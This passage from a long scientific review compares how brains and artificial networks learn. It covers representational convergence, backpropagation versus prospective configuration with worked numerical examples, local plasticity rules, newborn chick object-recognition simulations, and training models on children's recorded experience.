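However, convergence is easy to overstate. Huh and colleagues found that agreement between vision models and language models rose with ability, but reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. They leave open whether this score reflects weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

Some of the reported similarity is also an artefact of measurement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that common scores rise with the number of units in a network even when two representations are unrelated. Reporting only the best match among all pairs of layers from two networks inflates the score further, and deeper networks have more pairs that could match by chance. To correct for this, they shuffled the images, so that any remaining similarity was due to chance, and measured how far the real score exceeded the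 shuffled one.

After this correction, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the networks still had similar sets of close neighbours for each image. If each of 1,001 images has a list of 10 neighbours, the lists from two unrelated networks will overlap by about 10/1,000, or 1%, by chance. A score of 0.16 can therefore be far above chance and still leave most of the structure unexplained.

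The problem with layers also affects comparisons with brains. Nayebi and colleagues used whichever layer best predicted each visual area, which should have favoured deep networks, but a shallow network predicted them best, so this bias does not explain their result. The fitting step is a more serious concern, because Gröger and colleagues cite work showing that fits with very many units can inflate scores and fail to identify the networks that are really brain-like.

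Several objectives may fit brain data about equally well partly because they all miss the same things. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, found that none of 14 networks fully captured how higher areas of the human brain represent objects, whatever their architecture or training.

Many comparisons also used pretrained networks that differ in objective, architecture and data all at once. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) makes this criticism and instead trains many versions of a single model, DINOv3, under controlled conditions. This is clearly better for studying the effects of size and data, but it reveals less about objectives because every version belongs to the same self-supervised family.

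Architecture could also explain some of the agreement. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models resembled each other more before training (0.864) than after it (0.612). The number of units can inflate the similarity score it uses, so the exact values may not mean much. But training does not change the number of units, so it does seem to have made these models less alike.

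### Changing the experience

In model fitting, researchers compare a trained network with a brain that has already learned, and try to infer from the resemblance how the brain learned. Zhong and colleagues instead varied the animals' experience and found that most of the change in visual cortex did not need reward. This finding doesn't depend on a model, a similarity score or a choice of layer. Even a perfect fit by a contrastive network could not have established it, because training on reward might have produced the same representation.

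The mouse experiment's method could also clarify other results. MIT's *How visual learning happens in the brain* describes a July 2026 study in which animals and a brain-like network learned to identify the same objects, and the network reorganised itself much as the animals' brains did. Similar changes during learning are better evidence that the two learn alike than a match at a single moment. But given the mouse results, animals that only looked at the objects might have changed in the same way.

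The mouse experiment does not show which objective replaces reward, or whether there is one. The two leaf corridors used different parts of one photograph, and the mice's neurons came to separate them. A contrastive network that treats two crops of a photograph as views of the same image would pull their representations together. Such a network would push them apart if it instead treated each corridor as its own image or matched things seen close together in time. An autoencoder might also separate them, because reconstructing each corridor requires encoding how it differs from the other.

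Experimenters could distinguish some of these possibilities by changing the order of the images. If mice always saw the two leaf textures one right after the other, an objective that matches responses to images close together in time should make the neurons' responses to the two textures more alike. An objective of reconstructing each image separately would not necessarily do so. Even a clear result would not show which learning rule the cortex uses, since Hebbian rules and backpropagation can both reduce reconstruction error.

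## One error corrected by two learning rules

Even if researchers knew the objective of the mouse's visual cortex, they would still have to find its learning rule. Two networks with the same wiring, starting weights, data and objective can learn different things from a single mistake if their learning rules differ.

*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a bear that expects to hear water and smell salmon whenever it sees a river. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because it has injured an ear. It should now expect the sound less, but the smell as much as before.

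The smallest network that can represent this has one input (seeing the river), one hidden unit, and two outputs (sound and smell). The input and all three weights are 1, so the hidden unit and both outputs are also 1. The targets are 0 for sound and 1 for smell, the step size is 0.2, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors.

### How backpropagation assigns the error

The error of an output is its target minus its activity, which makes −1 for sound and 0 for smell. The hidden unit has no target, so backpropagation calculates an error for it from the units it feeds:

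error of hidden unit = sum of (weight to each output × error of that output)

Here this is 1 × (−1) + 1 × 0 = −1. In a deeper network, the same calculation then gives the errors of the layer before, and so on back to the input. (If a unit passes its input through a curved function, its error is also multiplied by the slope of that function.) Every weight then changes by

step size × receiver's error × sender's activity

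The weight into the hidden unit and the weight to the sound output both change by 0.2 × (−1) × 1 = −0.2, from 1 to 0.8. The weight to the smell output stays at 1 because the smell had no error. When the bear next sees the river, the hidden unit is at 0.8 and the sound output is at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The smell output is at 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, so the bear is less sure of the salmon even though it was right about it.

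This happens because each slope describes how changing one weight affects the loss while the others stay fixed. Lowering the weight into the hidden unit reduces the error in the sound output, but it also lowers the smell output. The weight to the smell output cannot compensate until the next visit, when there is an error in the smell to correct. If the bear keeps returning to the silent river, its expectation of salmon falls to about 0.76 on the second update and then climbs back towards 1.

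### Why brains probably do not run it literally

Whittington and Bogacz (2019), in *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, discuss why neuroscientists long thought that brains could not learn by back-propagation. The most serious problem is that synapses change in response to local signals. But in an ordinary artificial network, a separate program computes the errors, and an early unit's error depends on everything downstream of it.

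Backpropagation also uses each weight twice, to carry activity forward and errors back. Synapses mostly work in one direction, so a brain would need a second connection of matching strength to carry the errors. Neurons in the cortex connect in both directions more often than chance predicts, but not always. Real neurons also send spikes, which either happen or don't, so it is not obvious how to calculate a slope for them.

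Researchers have since weakened all these objections. In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) showed that errors can travel back through fixed random weights and still train several layers. In the bear's network, a return weight of 0.5 from the sound output would give the hidden unit an error of −0.5 instead of −1. The weight into it would fall to 0.9 instead of 0.8, a smaller change but in the right direction.

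Several models supply the missing local errors by placing the error inside the neuron. In *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, a 2025 simulation, a neuron's outer dendrites (dendrites are the branches on which it receives input) receive excitation from higher areas and inhibition from neighbouring cells. The difference between the two serves as the neuron's error and drives plasticity in its synapses.

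### Settling first, learning afterwards

Most such models are designed to match backpropagation as closely as possible. Song and colleagues argue that brains instead use what they call prospective configuration. The network's activity first settles into a pattern that fits the outcome better, and the weights then change to make that pattern more likely next time.

They use a predictive coding network, a model of the cortex in which some neurons carry values and others carry errors. The error of a unit is the difference between its activity and what the previous layer predicts for it. Adding up the squares of all the errors and halving the sum gives a quantity called the energy. During learning, the input and outputs are held at what the bear actually saw, heard and smelled, and the hidden unit moves to wherever the energy is lowest. If h is its activity, then

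energy = ½ [(h − 1)² + (0 − h)² + (1 − h)²]

The first term is the hidden unit's own error, since the input predicts that it should be 1. The other two are the errors for sound and smell. Song and colleagues compare the network to a machine held together by springs. Here, three equal springs pull h towards 1, 0 and 1, so it comes to rest at the average of those values, 2/3.

The errors are now 2/3 − 1 = −1/3 for the hidden unit, 0 − 2/3 = −2/3 for the sound and 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 for the smell. The smell has acquired a positive error because the lower hidden activity would no longer predict it fully. The weights then change by the same formula as before:

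- into the hidden unit: 0.2 × (−1/3) × 1 = −0.067
- to the sound output: 0.2 × (−2/3) × 2/3 = −0.089
- to the smell output: 0.2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = +0.044

The last change offsets most of the damage to the smell within the same update.

| After one silent visit | Backpropagation | Prospective configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Weight into the hidden unit | 0.80 | 0.933 |
| Weight to the sound output | 0.80 | 0.911 |
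| Weight to the smell output | 1.00 | 1.044 |
| Expected sound (target 0) | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Expected smell (target 1) | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Unwanted change ÷ wanted change | 0.56 | 0.17 |

Prospective configuration also learned less about the sound, so comparing only the smell would exaggerate its advantage. The last row therefore divides the change in smell by the change in sound, and this ratio is about three times as large for backpropagation. A smaller step size does not solve the problem. At 0.078, backpropagation also brings the sound to 0.85, but the smell drops to 0.92. Over many visits at the original step size, the lowest value the smell reaches is about 0.93 with prospective configuration and 0.76 with backpropagation.

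Changes at each synapse depend only on the activity of the error neuron on one side and the value neuron on the other, so the rule is a form of Hebbian plasticity. Whittington and Bogacz point out that the network also doesn't need a signal to start learning. If the outputs aren't fixed, the errors settle at zero and the weights don't change. But the model still sends errors back through connections that match the forward ones, and it pairs each value neuron with its own error neuron, more neatly than the cortex's diffuse wiring suggests.

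One network follows the slope of the loss and the other the slope of the energy, so one could object that they don't share an objective. *Dendritic Localized Learning* (2025) raises this problem for equilibrium propagation, a related method in which a lower energy need not mean a lower loss on the task. Song and colleagues reply that in their own network the loss is one of the terms in the energy. If training can bring the energy to zero, the loss must be zero as well. The two networks also make identical predictions whenever their weights are identical. A perfect answer is therefore the same for both, but before training reaches it, a change that lowers the energy may not lower the loss.

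### Larger networks

Song and colleagues measure interference in networks of any size by the angle between the direction in which the outputs should have moved and the direction in which they did. The cosine of this angle is 1 when the outputs move directly toward the target. For the bear's first update, it is 0.87 with backpropagation and 0.99 with prospective configuration. In random networks with up to 25 layers of weights, the cosine fell with depth under backpropagation but stayed much higher under prospective configuration. In a network without hidden layers, it is 1 under either rule because the outputs share no weights.

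They also trained both kinds of network to recognise small pictures of clothing, choosing the best step size for each rule separately. Prospective configuration learned faster in a 15-layer network. It also did better when the weights changed after every picture, when there were few pictures to learn from, and when two tasks alternated. Its lead was especially large when the researchers kept reshuffling what half of the outputs stood for, so that the network had to revise some of its knowledge and keep the rest. Prospective configuration also did better in a convolutional network, the usual design for images, trained on colour photographs, and in agents learning three classic control problems from reward.

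Animals face these conditions, but they were also chosen to bring out a difference between the learning rules. Most of the networks trained on clothing pictures had only 32 units in each hidden layer. Song and colleagues explain that the best networks for these pictures are so large that they get more than 95% right whatever the learning rule, leaving nothing to compare. "Faster" here means with fewer examples, not with less computing. The activity typically took about 60 rounds to settle before each change of weights, whereas backpropagation needs one pass back through the layers.

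### Learning about what was not there

The two rules lead to different predictions when a relevant unit is silent. Backpropagation multiplies each weight change by the sending unit's activity, so connections from a silent unit cannot change. Under the other rule, activity settles before the weights change, so the outcome can first switch that unit on, which allows its connections to change.

Song and colleagues apply this to an earlier experiment in which 24 people moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it off course. The push came from one side when the background was blue and from the other when it was red. After a phase without pushes, the participants sometimes got the push previously paired with blue while the background was red. One such trial changed how they moved the next time the background was blue.

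A network with one hidden unit for each background reproduced the result when trained with prospective configuration. The push activated the "blue" unit through the connection between them, so the weights from that unit could change. With backpropagation, the "blue" unit stayed inactive, its outgoing weights did not change, and the network failed to match the data. Larger networks with full connections between layers gave the same result. Song and colleagues report similar results for conditioning experiments in which animals learned about a stimulus that was absent at the time.

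In another experiment, 16 people chose repeatedly between two options, one of which paid off more often, and the better option sometimes changed. When participants lost money and then switched, activity rose in the medial prefrontal cortex, which tracks expected reward. They had apparently concluded from the loss that the other option was now better. Prospective configuration reproduced this rise with a single hidden unit representing which option was currently better, but backpropagation did not.

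These fits show that a simple circuit could produce behaviour that researchers had explained with abstract statistical models. They are weaker as evidence against backpropagation. The researchers built the right hidden units into the small networks, and for the choice task they tried only three step sizes and three spreads of starting weights. A brain could also have learned, by any rule, to infer the current situation from feedback and hold it in its ongoing activity. People would then seem to settle before they learn, even if their synapses followed the gradient.

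### A local rule that learns to see

Prospective configuration still needs errors to travel between layers. Halvagal and Zenke (2023), in *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations*, tested how much a network can learn if they don't. Their rule changes a synapse by

step size × sender's activity × [ −(rate of change of receiver's activity) + λ × (receiver's activity − its average) / variance ]

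where the variance measures how much the receiver's activity usually fluctuates, and the constant λ sets the balance between the two parts. (For curved units, the slope comes in here too.)

The first, predictive part weakens active synapses while the receiving neuron's activity is rising and strengthens them while it is falling, which favours responses that stay the same from one moment to the next. An object usually stays in view longer than a particular angle or shadow, so steady responses tend to be responses to objects. On its own, this part would silence the neuron, because a constant output is perfectly predictable. The second, Hebbian part prevents this collapse by pushing activity away from its average. Contrastive learning avoids the same collapse by comparing different images.

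Suppose the sender's activity is 1 and the receiver's is 3, and the receiver's activity has an average of 1 and a variance of 4. With λ at 1, the Hebbian part is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. The synapse strengthens if the receiver's activity is steady, but weakens if that activity is rising at a rate of 1, because the bracket is then −1 + 0.5 = −0.5.

Halvagal and Zenke applied the rule separately in every layer of a deep network, along with a term that kept the neurons in a layer from all responding alike. They showed the network pairs of altered versions of the same photograph, as if an object had moved between two glances. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the object's category from the network's output. The classifier was right 63.2% of the time, compared with 31.6% for one given the raw pixels. Without the predictive part of the rule, accuracy was 27.0%, so purely Hebbian learning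 had made the images harder to classify than they were as raw pixels.

The rule also reproduced changes seen in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a high-level area for recognising objects, after earlier experimenters altered what the monkeys saw. Together with the classifier's results, this makes the rule a good candidate for how a visual cortex could learn without reward, as the mice in the corridors seem to have done.

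Backpropagation still did better. When Halvagal and Zenke applied the same kind of objective only at the output and sent errors back through all the layers, the classifier reached 72.5%. They trained the networks until learning converged, so a difference in learning speed doesn't fully explain the 9.3-point gap. The gap also can't be attributed to the learning rule alone, because each layer in the local version had its own objective.

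### Whether the rule affects more than speed

Many researchers think that whatever rule the brain uses must approximate the gradient. The argument, which the neuroscientists Blake Richards and Konrad Kording have made in a general form, starts from how the loss responds to a small change in the weights:

change in loss ≈ sum of (slope for each weight × change in that weight)

If the loss goes down, this sum is negative, so the changes point at least partly down the slope. Any rule that reliably improves performance in small steps therefore resembles gradient descent in this respect. On this view, the learning rule mainly affects how directly a network moves downhill, and so how fast it learns, while the objective, the data and the architecture have more influence on what it learns.

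The textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* notes that gradient descent remains the universal standard for leading models, despite the alternatives researchers have proposed. This shows how well the method works on computers, where exact gradients take little compute and examples are plentiful, but not that evolution arrived at the same method.

The bear's network is a good test of the second half. In their first update, the two rules change the three weights in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.92, so prospective configuration does approximate the gradient. Yet for the same amount of learning, it does a third as much damage as backpropagation. Many different updates are "at least partly downhill", and the side effects of learning depend on which one a rule makes. If the visits go on until both outputs are right, however, the two rules end with nearly the same weight into the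 hidden unit, about 0.78 with backpropagation and 0.76 with prospective configuration.

In *Beyond gradients*, Scott and Frank (2024) give a stronger reason to think that the learning rule affects more than speed. The gradient for a layer combines two things: which inputs the units respond to and which units respond together. Scott and Frank's rule controls these separately, so the weights don't have to move directly towards a solution to the current task. By choosing which of the two may change, they could reduce interference between tasks or encourage a network to carry over what it had learned. The rule therefore affected how the network generalised, which is part of what it learned.

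The evidence so far suggests that the learning rule matters less when a network has more spare units and trains longer on plentiful, stable data. Animals rarely learn under such conditions. A bear has to decide whether to fish after one unusual visit to the river, and a rule that makes it stop expecting the smell of salmon, even for a week, could do it real harm.

### Teaching signals in single neurons

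Recordings from animals have begun to narrow down the possible rules. Some older theories assumed that a chemical such as dopamine broadcasts a single signal to all synapses, instead of individual errors. Whittington and Bogacz note that such learning is slow and gets worse as networks grow. But according to MIT, neuroscientists doubted that the brain could deliver anything more precise, and this was hard to test because nobody knows how a given neuron contributes to an ordinary skill such as playing the piano.

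Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, avoided this problem by designing the skill a mouse had to learn. They connected two intermingled groups of four or five neurons in the mouse's cortex to a computer, and rewarded the mouse for changing the neurons' activity in a way the experimenters had defined. They therefore knew what each of these neurons contributed to success.

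Francioni and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) report that the dendrites carried signals about reward and error, and that the sign of these signals depended on the neuron's role in the task. The signals predicted how activity would change during learning, and the mice learned less well when the researchers disrupted the signals with light. This is the most direct evidence yet that the cortex sends different teaching signals to different neurons, and strong evidence that a single broadcast signal is not the whole explanation.

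Evidence that each neuron receives its own error cannot distinguish backpropagation from prospective configuration, because both rules provide one. The finding that animals' brains and networks trained by gradient descent change in similar ways as they learn to recognise objects cannot distinguish them either. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, a July 2026 study of this kind, treats gradient descent as a way to calculate how a system should change to do a task well, and leaves open whether neurons arrive at those changes in the same way.

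The two rules may also be less distinct than they seem. Song and colleagues acknowledge that if the weights change after only the first few rounds of settling, their network makes the same updates as backpropagation. *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (2026) describes a circuit model in which one adjustable number sets how strongly errors push on the activity of neurons. With a weak push, the circuit learns much as backpropagation does. With a strong push, its activity moves towards a target before its synapses change. A brain could fall anywhere on this scale, and its areas could differ. Measuring how far neurons' activity shifts between when an animal discovers its mistake and when its synapses change would help to place them.

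## Chicks, children and networks given the same experience

Brains and networks may learn different things because they have seen different things, whatever their objectives and learning rules. Image networks usually train on millions of pictures from thousands of categories, whereas a newly hatched chick can learn to recognise an object when it has never seen any other. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, tried to remove this difference. They used a video game engine to copy the surroundings of chicks that had grown up with a single object in an experiment, then trained networks on images from a camera moving through the copy.

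### A week with one object

Chicks suit this kind of experiment because they can walk on their first day and don't need a parent. Young rats and monkeys do, and Wood and Wood (2015) point out in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* that living with a parent could already teach them how an object's appearance changes.

Each of the 35 chicks hatched in darkness and then lived alone in a white chamber with a screen at either end. For a week, the only object in the chamber was a virtual one, about 8 centimetres long, that turned back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. Chicks imprint on objects they see soon after hatching, so these chicks became attached to the virtual object and tried to stay near it.

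In the second week, the screens showed the imprinted object at one end and an unfamiliar object at the other for 20 minutes in every hour. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time near the imprinted object. The chicks recognised the object in all 12 viewpoint ranges tested, 11 of which were new to them. They did well even when the new view of the imprinted object differed more from the familiar view, pixel by pixel, than the unfamiliar object did, a case in which simple image matching would have sent them to the wrong screen.

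### The same chamber for networks

In the virtual chamber, a simulated agent moved to a random spot while facing the object, turned its head in each direction and then picked another spot. A camera on its head recorded images 64 pixels wide. The networks started from random weights and trained on these images without labels. Each network's images came from a copy of one of the four conditions in which chicks had grown up.

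Pandey and colleagues then froze each network's weights and added a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the network's outputs and compares it with a threshold. They trained the classifier on labelled images of both objects from 11 of the viewpoint ranges and tested whether it could tell the objects apart in the twelfth, where guessing would score 50%.

The first comparison varied the objective. Five self-supervised methods, each with the same 18-layer architecture and 10,000 images, scored from 68.5% for a variational autoencoder, which reconstructs images, to 82.6% for SimCLR, a contrastive method. The comparison is close to fair, although some training settings also differed between methods.

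To measure the effect of architecture, they tested networks that had not been trained at all. All of these were convolutional, which means that each unit looks at a small patch of the image and that the same weights apply everywhere in it. This builds in an assumption about images, that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting in another. More layers build in more structure of this kind, and untrained scores rose from 60.1% with 10 layers to 76.1% with 34. The untrained 34-layer network therefore beat the trained 18-layer autoencoder. (Only the network was untrained. Its classifier still learned from labels.)

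Training helped the small networks most:

| Network and objective | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, contrastive over time | 52.5% | 77.2% | 24.7 |
| 10 layers, SimCLR | 60.1% | 88.9% | 28.8 |
| 34 layers, SimCLR | 76.1% | 80.3% | 4.2 |

The pattern held for training sets of 5,000 to 80,000 images, so a shortage of data alone does not explain the larger networks' results. Built-in structure and learning seem able to substitute for each other on this task. The objective changed the score by 14 points, the untrained architecture by 16 and training by up to 29, but these figures depend on which options the researchers tried, so they do not give a general ranking.

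The objective also affected how much a network gained from more experience. The 10-layer SimCLR network kept improving up to about 20,000 images, while an autoencoder did not improve with more images.

Another version, GreedyInfoMax, worked without full backpropagation. It divides a network into blocks, gives each block its own contrastive loss and stops errors from passing between blocks, though errors still travel back through the few layers inside each block. Networks with 10, 34 and 50 layers all scored well above chance and far better than untrained ones, so this task does not require errors to travel through the whole network. As with Halvagal and Zenke's rule, the separate objectives make it hard to isolate the effect of the learning rule. These networks also trained on 80,000 images, compared with 10,000 for the first five methods.

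### Learning from time

SimCLR makes its matching pairs by altering pictures. Chicks have no such program, but they do see things in order, and two glimpses a fraction of a second apart usually show the same thing. A contrastive objective can use this by treating successive frames as a match:

loss = −log [ (e^s(next frame) + e^s(frame after that)) / sum of e^s(other frame) over all other frames ]

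As before, s is the similarity of two encodings, here scaled by a constant. Suppose a frame is compared with the two that follow it and with two from other times. If all four scores are 0, the fraction is 2/4 and the loss is 0.69. Raising the scores of the two following frames to 2, while the other two stay at 0, lowers the loss to 0.13.

The window of three frames represents about 300 milliseconds, during which the object in the chamber, turning at 20 degrees a second, moves about 6 degrees. Training links each view to its neighbours, and those to theirs, across the whole range. But the loss treats frames from other times as non-matches, even though in this chamber they usually show the same object, so the network gets no signal that all the views belong to one object. The loss favours an encoding that changes gradually as the view changes. Only the test can show whether such an encoding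 also separates this object from another.

With time as its only training signal, a four-layer network rose from near-chance accuracy to 77.2%. Pandey and colleagues also tested transformers, which split an image into patches and learn which ones to combine, whereas convolutional networks have that structure built in. The transformers did moderately worse than the convolutional networks but still matched or exceeded the chicks.

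Independent evidence suggests that chicks learn from how images change over time. In earlier experiments, chicks raised with objects that moved too fast or too jerkily failed to develop normal object recognition. Wood and Wood's 2015 study complicates this a little. Ten chicks saw only three images of an object, 15 degrees apart, which changed abruptly once a second, yet they still preferred that object on 59% of trials across new viewpoints. However, the chicks could walk around, so their own movement would have produced some smooth change in what they saw.

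A network can match a chick's overall accuracy but do worse on different views. Pandey and colleagues therefore correlated each network's scores on the 12 viewpoint ranges with the chicks' average scores, and did the same for each individual chick. Every network that learned from time, except the smallest transformer, correlated with the average at least as strongly as a typical chick did. The chicks' pattern was consistent, with an average reliability of 0.84 across repeated random splits into two groups.

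This is good evidence that the networks and the chicks do worse on the same views, but the standard is easier to meet than it sounds. Each chick had only 14 trials per viewpoint range, so chance affects its pattern of results more than that of a network tested on thousands of images. Some views may also be hard for any system that has learned the object from one side, whatever its objective.

### Testing the comparison

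The labelled classifier's situation differed most from the chicks'. It saw labelled views of both objects from nearly every side, whereas a chick had seen one object from one side and chose between the screens without instruction. When the classifier learned from only one viewpoint range, its scores fell but stayed well above chance.

Pandey and colleagues also tested the time-based networks without labels. They trained a decoder to reconstruct the images from the chamber, then compared its errors on the two test objects. They counted a lower error on the imprinted object as recognition, and the convolutional network and three of the four transformers met this criterion.

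This is the fairest of the tests, but the effect is small. Although the convolutional network's result was highly significant (t = 9.0), it came from about 4,800 images, so its average error differed between the objects by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the errors are normally distributed, a network that picked the image with the lower error would be right in about 57% of random pairs. A chick can look many times during a 20-minute trial, so its scores are not directly comparable with this estimate either. Still, much of the networks' apparent skill seems to depend on the labelled classifier.

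Freezing the networks' weights during testing is easier to defend. Chicks' brains keep changing, but the imprinting period had ended before the tests, and earlier work found that running many test trials barely changed what a chick had imprinted on.

The amount of experience needs recounting. Pandey and colleagues use the rough assumption that a brain learns from one image every tenth of a second. At that rate, their largest training set amounts to

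80,000 / 10 = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours

of waking life. (They give about four hours, which fits if a chick sleeps half the time.) A chick would take in about 3 million images in its first week, far more than the networks had. But the networks went through their images 100 times, which makes 8 million presentations. The chick's images were repetitive as well, since the object would have repeated its turn about 50,000 times while the chick was awake. The networks saw fewer different views than the chicks but may have had more opportunities to learn from each one, so the 2.2 hours do not show that they learn faster.

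The simulated agent also wandered at random, while a chick goes where it wants, and the agent never saw its own wings or feet. It is hard to tell how much these differences matter, because the networks' results depended surprisingly little on what they had seen. Pandey and colleagues trained the same networks on the same number of images from head cameras that graduate students wore in everyday life. Seven of the 11 kinds of network did better on the chick test after training on this natural video, two did better after training on the chamber images, and two did about equally well after either.

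The researchers take this as evidence that even a bare chamber contains enough information to learn from. The result also weakens the case that matched experience made the networks resemble the chicks, since networks with quite different experience did about as well.

Chicks learn to recognise objects less reliably from line drawings than from shaded objects. In Wood and Wood (2024), *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, 12 chicks grew up with a line drawing of an object, without colour, texture or shading. After more than 100 hours with it, the group scored no better than chance when tested on line drawings, and only four individual chicks scored above chance. All 11 chicks raised with a normally shaded object succeeded. A network that learns as chicks do should fail in the same way when trained on line drawings, which would be a much harder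 test than succeeding in the original chamber.

### Inborn recognition or direct fit

When Justin Wood published the chick experiment in 2013, he concluded that newborn brains contain powerful machinery for recognising objects from any angle. This was a nativist reading, which holds that a newborn's experience is too sparse to teach it so much, so evolution must have supplied the rest. After the simulations, Wood and his co-authors now argue instead that the inborn part is general machinery for learning from the order in which things happen, and that the chick's experience in the chamber supplies the rest.

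Their new position draws on *Direct-fit to nature*, in which Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue that brains and artificial networks both work by adjusting huge numbers of connections to fit huge numbers of examples. On this view, neither needs to discover the rules that produced the examples. They only need to interpolate, or work out a new case from similar past ones.

Hasson and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three hidden layers, each with 300 units, that they trained on 10,000 points from a wave, all between −5 and 5. The network predicted new points in that range almost perfectly but failed between 5 and 15, although someone who knew the wave's formula could have predicted those points easily. When they trained the same network on an arbitrary curve with no simple formula between −15 and 15, it predicted new points across the whole range. A network that cannot extrapolate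 can therefore still do well if its training samples cover nearly everything it will encounter.

Direct fit works only if the world is regular, the learner samples it widely and has enough adjustable connections, the objective is useful, and something stops the learner from fitting noise. To show why regularity matters, Hasson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network learned randomly shuffled labels for a set of images almost perfectly, but its predictions for new images were useless. With correct labels, the same network and learning rule generalised well.

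They also dispute the premise that a child's experience is poor. In a year, people may see thousands of examples of an everyday category, each from thousands of angles, and hear several million words. The chick results support this argument in one respect, because a moving animal sees far more different images of a single turning object than "one object" suggests.

Direct fit explains the chicks' success on new views less easily. If a learner can only interpolate, a week of seeing 60 degrees of an object should not prepare it for the other sides. The chicks might have seen more angles by moving around, or they might have learned to detect small features that remain visible as the object turns, a possibility that Pandey and colleagues leave open. In the networks, the classifier learned from the missing views, which made the task much closer to interpolation. When the classifier learned from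 only one range of views, scores fell, as expected under direct fit.

The simulations show that an inborn object recogniser is not necessary to explain the chicks' success, at least if chicks have some equivalent of the classifier, but they do not show that chicks lack such a recogniser. A nativist could reply that a convolutional architecture and a rule for matching successive views are themselves inborn structure. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes inborn content, such as a concept of an object, from inborn learning machinery, such as an objective or an architecture. The simulations are evidence against the need for inborn content, but they rely on inborn machinery. They also leave out the drive to stay near the imprinted object. That drive must come from evolution, and without it a chick could recognise the object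 and ignore it.

Both papers also liken training to natural selection, with random starting weights as the variation, but gradient descent does not choose among variants.

### Recordings from children's heads

Researchers cannot raise a child in a white chamber, but they can record what a child sees. In the SAYCam project, three young children wore cameras for about two hours a week. According to *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025), the recordings from one child, known as S, total 194 hours, and researchers have since labelled 58,000 frames in 26 classes for testing.

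Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on both sight and language using 61 hours of recordings from a single child, less than a week of waking experience. The network learned to associate words with the objects they refer to. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes the method as a version of CLIP, which applies the contrastive objective to pairs of images and words.

This result matters because the network had no built-in list of objects or meanings. But the objective can teach a word only if something in the picture tends to go with it, so "ball" should be much easier to learn than "want" or "yesterday". Vong and Lake (2025) also discuss open questions about how robust and general such learning is. *EgoBabyVLM* adds that existing tests tend to be small, cover a narrow range of language and use words that do not match the recordings.

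Orhan and Lake (2024) trained networks on video from a child's perspective, and their paper's title says the networks learned high-level visual representations "without strong inductive biases". This is the direct-fit argument applied to children. However, Aw and colleagues conclude from the wider research that self-supervised networks trained on children's recordings still fall far short of human abilities. They also do much worse than similar networks trained on photographs that people have selected. Methods that engineers developed on clean, varied pictures seem to learn poorly from blurred, repetitive video of a few rooms.

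Aw and colleagues looked for an objective better suited to such video. They used 868 hours of recordings, roughly three months of waking life, from 34 children aged about five months to five years. Their network receives one full frame and a tenth of another from 150 to 450 milliseconds later, and predicts the rest of the later frame. Its loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual frame.

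The network gets about 102 of the later frame's 1,024 patches. These are too few to show what the scene looks like, so it has to take the appearance from the earlier frame and use the patches to work out what moved. Like the chick networks, it learns from successive views, but by predicting the next one instead of giving them similar encodings.

The researchers could then test the trained network on several tasks without training it further. To find an object's outline, they shifted one patch of the object and checked which other parts of the picture the network moved with it. On this task, the network rivalled several systems trained on human-drawn outlines. Given two images from slightly different positions, like the views from two eyes, it judged which of two points was further away with over 90% accuracy. In short scenes where a hand pushed or lifted objects, it predicted the outcome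 correctly almost every time in most categories.

Training on 132 hours from one child gave similar results on most tasks. At the same rate, 132 hours is about two weeks of waking life.

V-JEPA2, a network that predicts its own internal features for hidden parts of a video, also did almost perfectly on the hand scenes when trained on its usual, much larger body of video, but not when trained on the children's recordings. The choice of objective may therefore matter more when data are limited. The comparison is imperfect because V-JEPA2 was not designed to produce answers to such questions directly, so the researchers had to devise a way to test it.

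Like the labelled classifier in the chick study, the questioning method gives the network some help, because someone had to know that moving a patch would reveal an object. A child's brain would need some way to do this for itself. Aw and colleagues compared their network mainly with other artificial systems, assuming that people would find these tasks easy. Their hand scenes did not test whether the network still represents an object after it goes out of sight, which would require a longer memory.

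### A child's quantity of words

The gap in experience is much larger for language models, which train on trillions of words. A common estimate is that an English-speaking child hears 100 million words by about age 12, so a trillion words is 10,000 times as much.

BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, asks researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words. The training text includes conversations with children, telephone calls, children's television subtitles and simplified Wikipedia articles, according to *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026). Only 39% of the first year's text resembled what a child might encounter. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that the organisers raised the share of child-oriented text to 70% for the second round.

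More than 30 entries took part in the first round, and the best beat leading large language models of the time on tests that included grammar and language understanding. Wilcox (2025) concludes that a model can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-scale amount of text, though not yet by cognitively plausible means. This is strong evidence against the claim that learning grammar from so few words requires inborn grammatical knowledge, but much weaker evidence about how children learn it.

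Part of the improvement came from extra training on the same text. One BabyLM model, for example, was released in versions trained on up to a billion words, or ten passes through its 100-million-word text, whereas a child hears most sentences once. The size of the text doesn't reflect this repetition, much as the number of images didn't for the chick networks.

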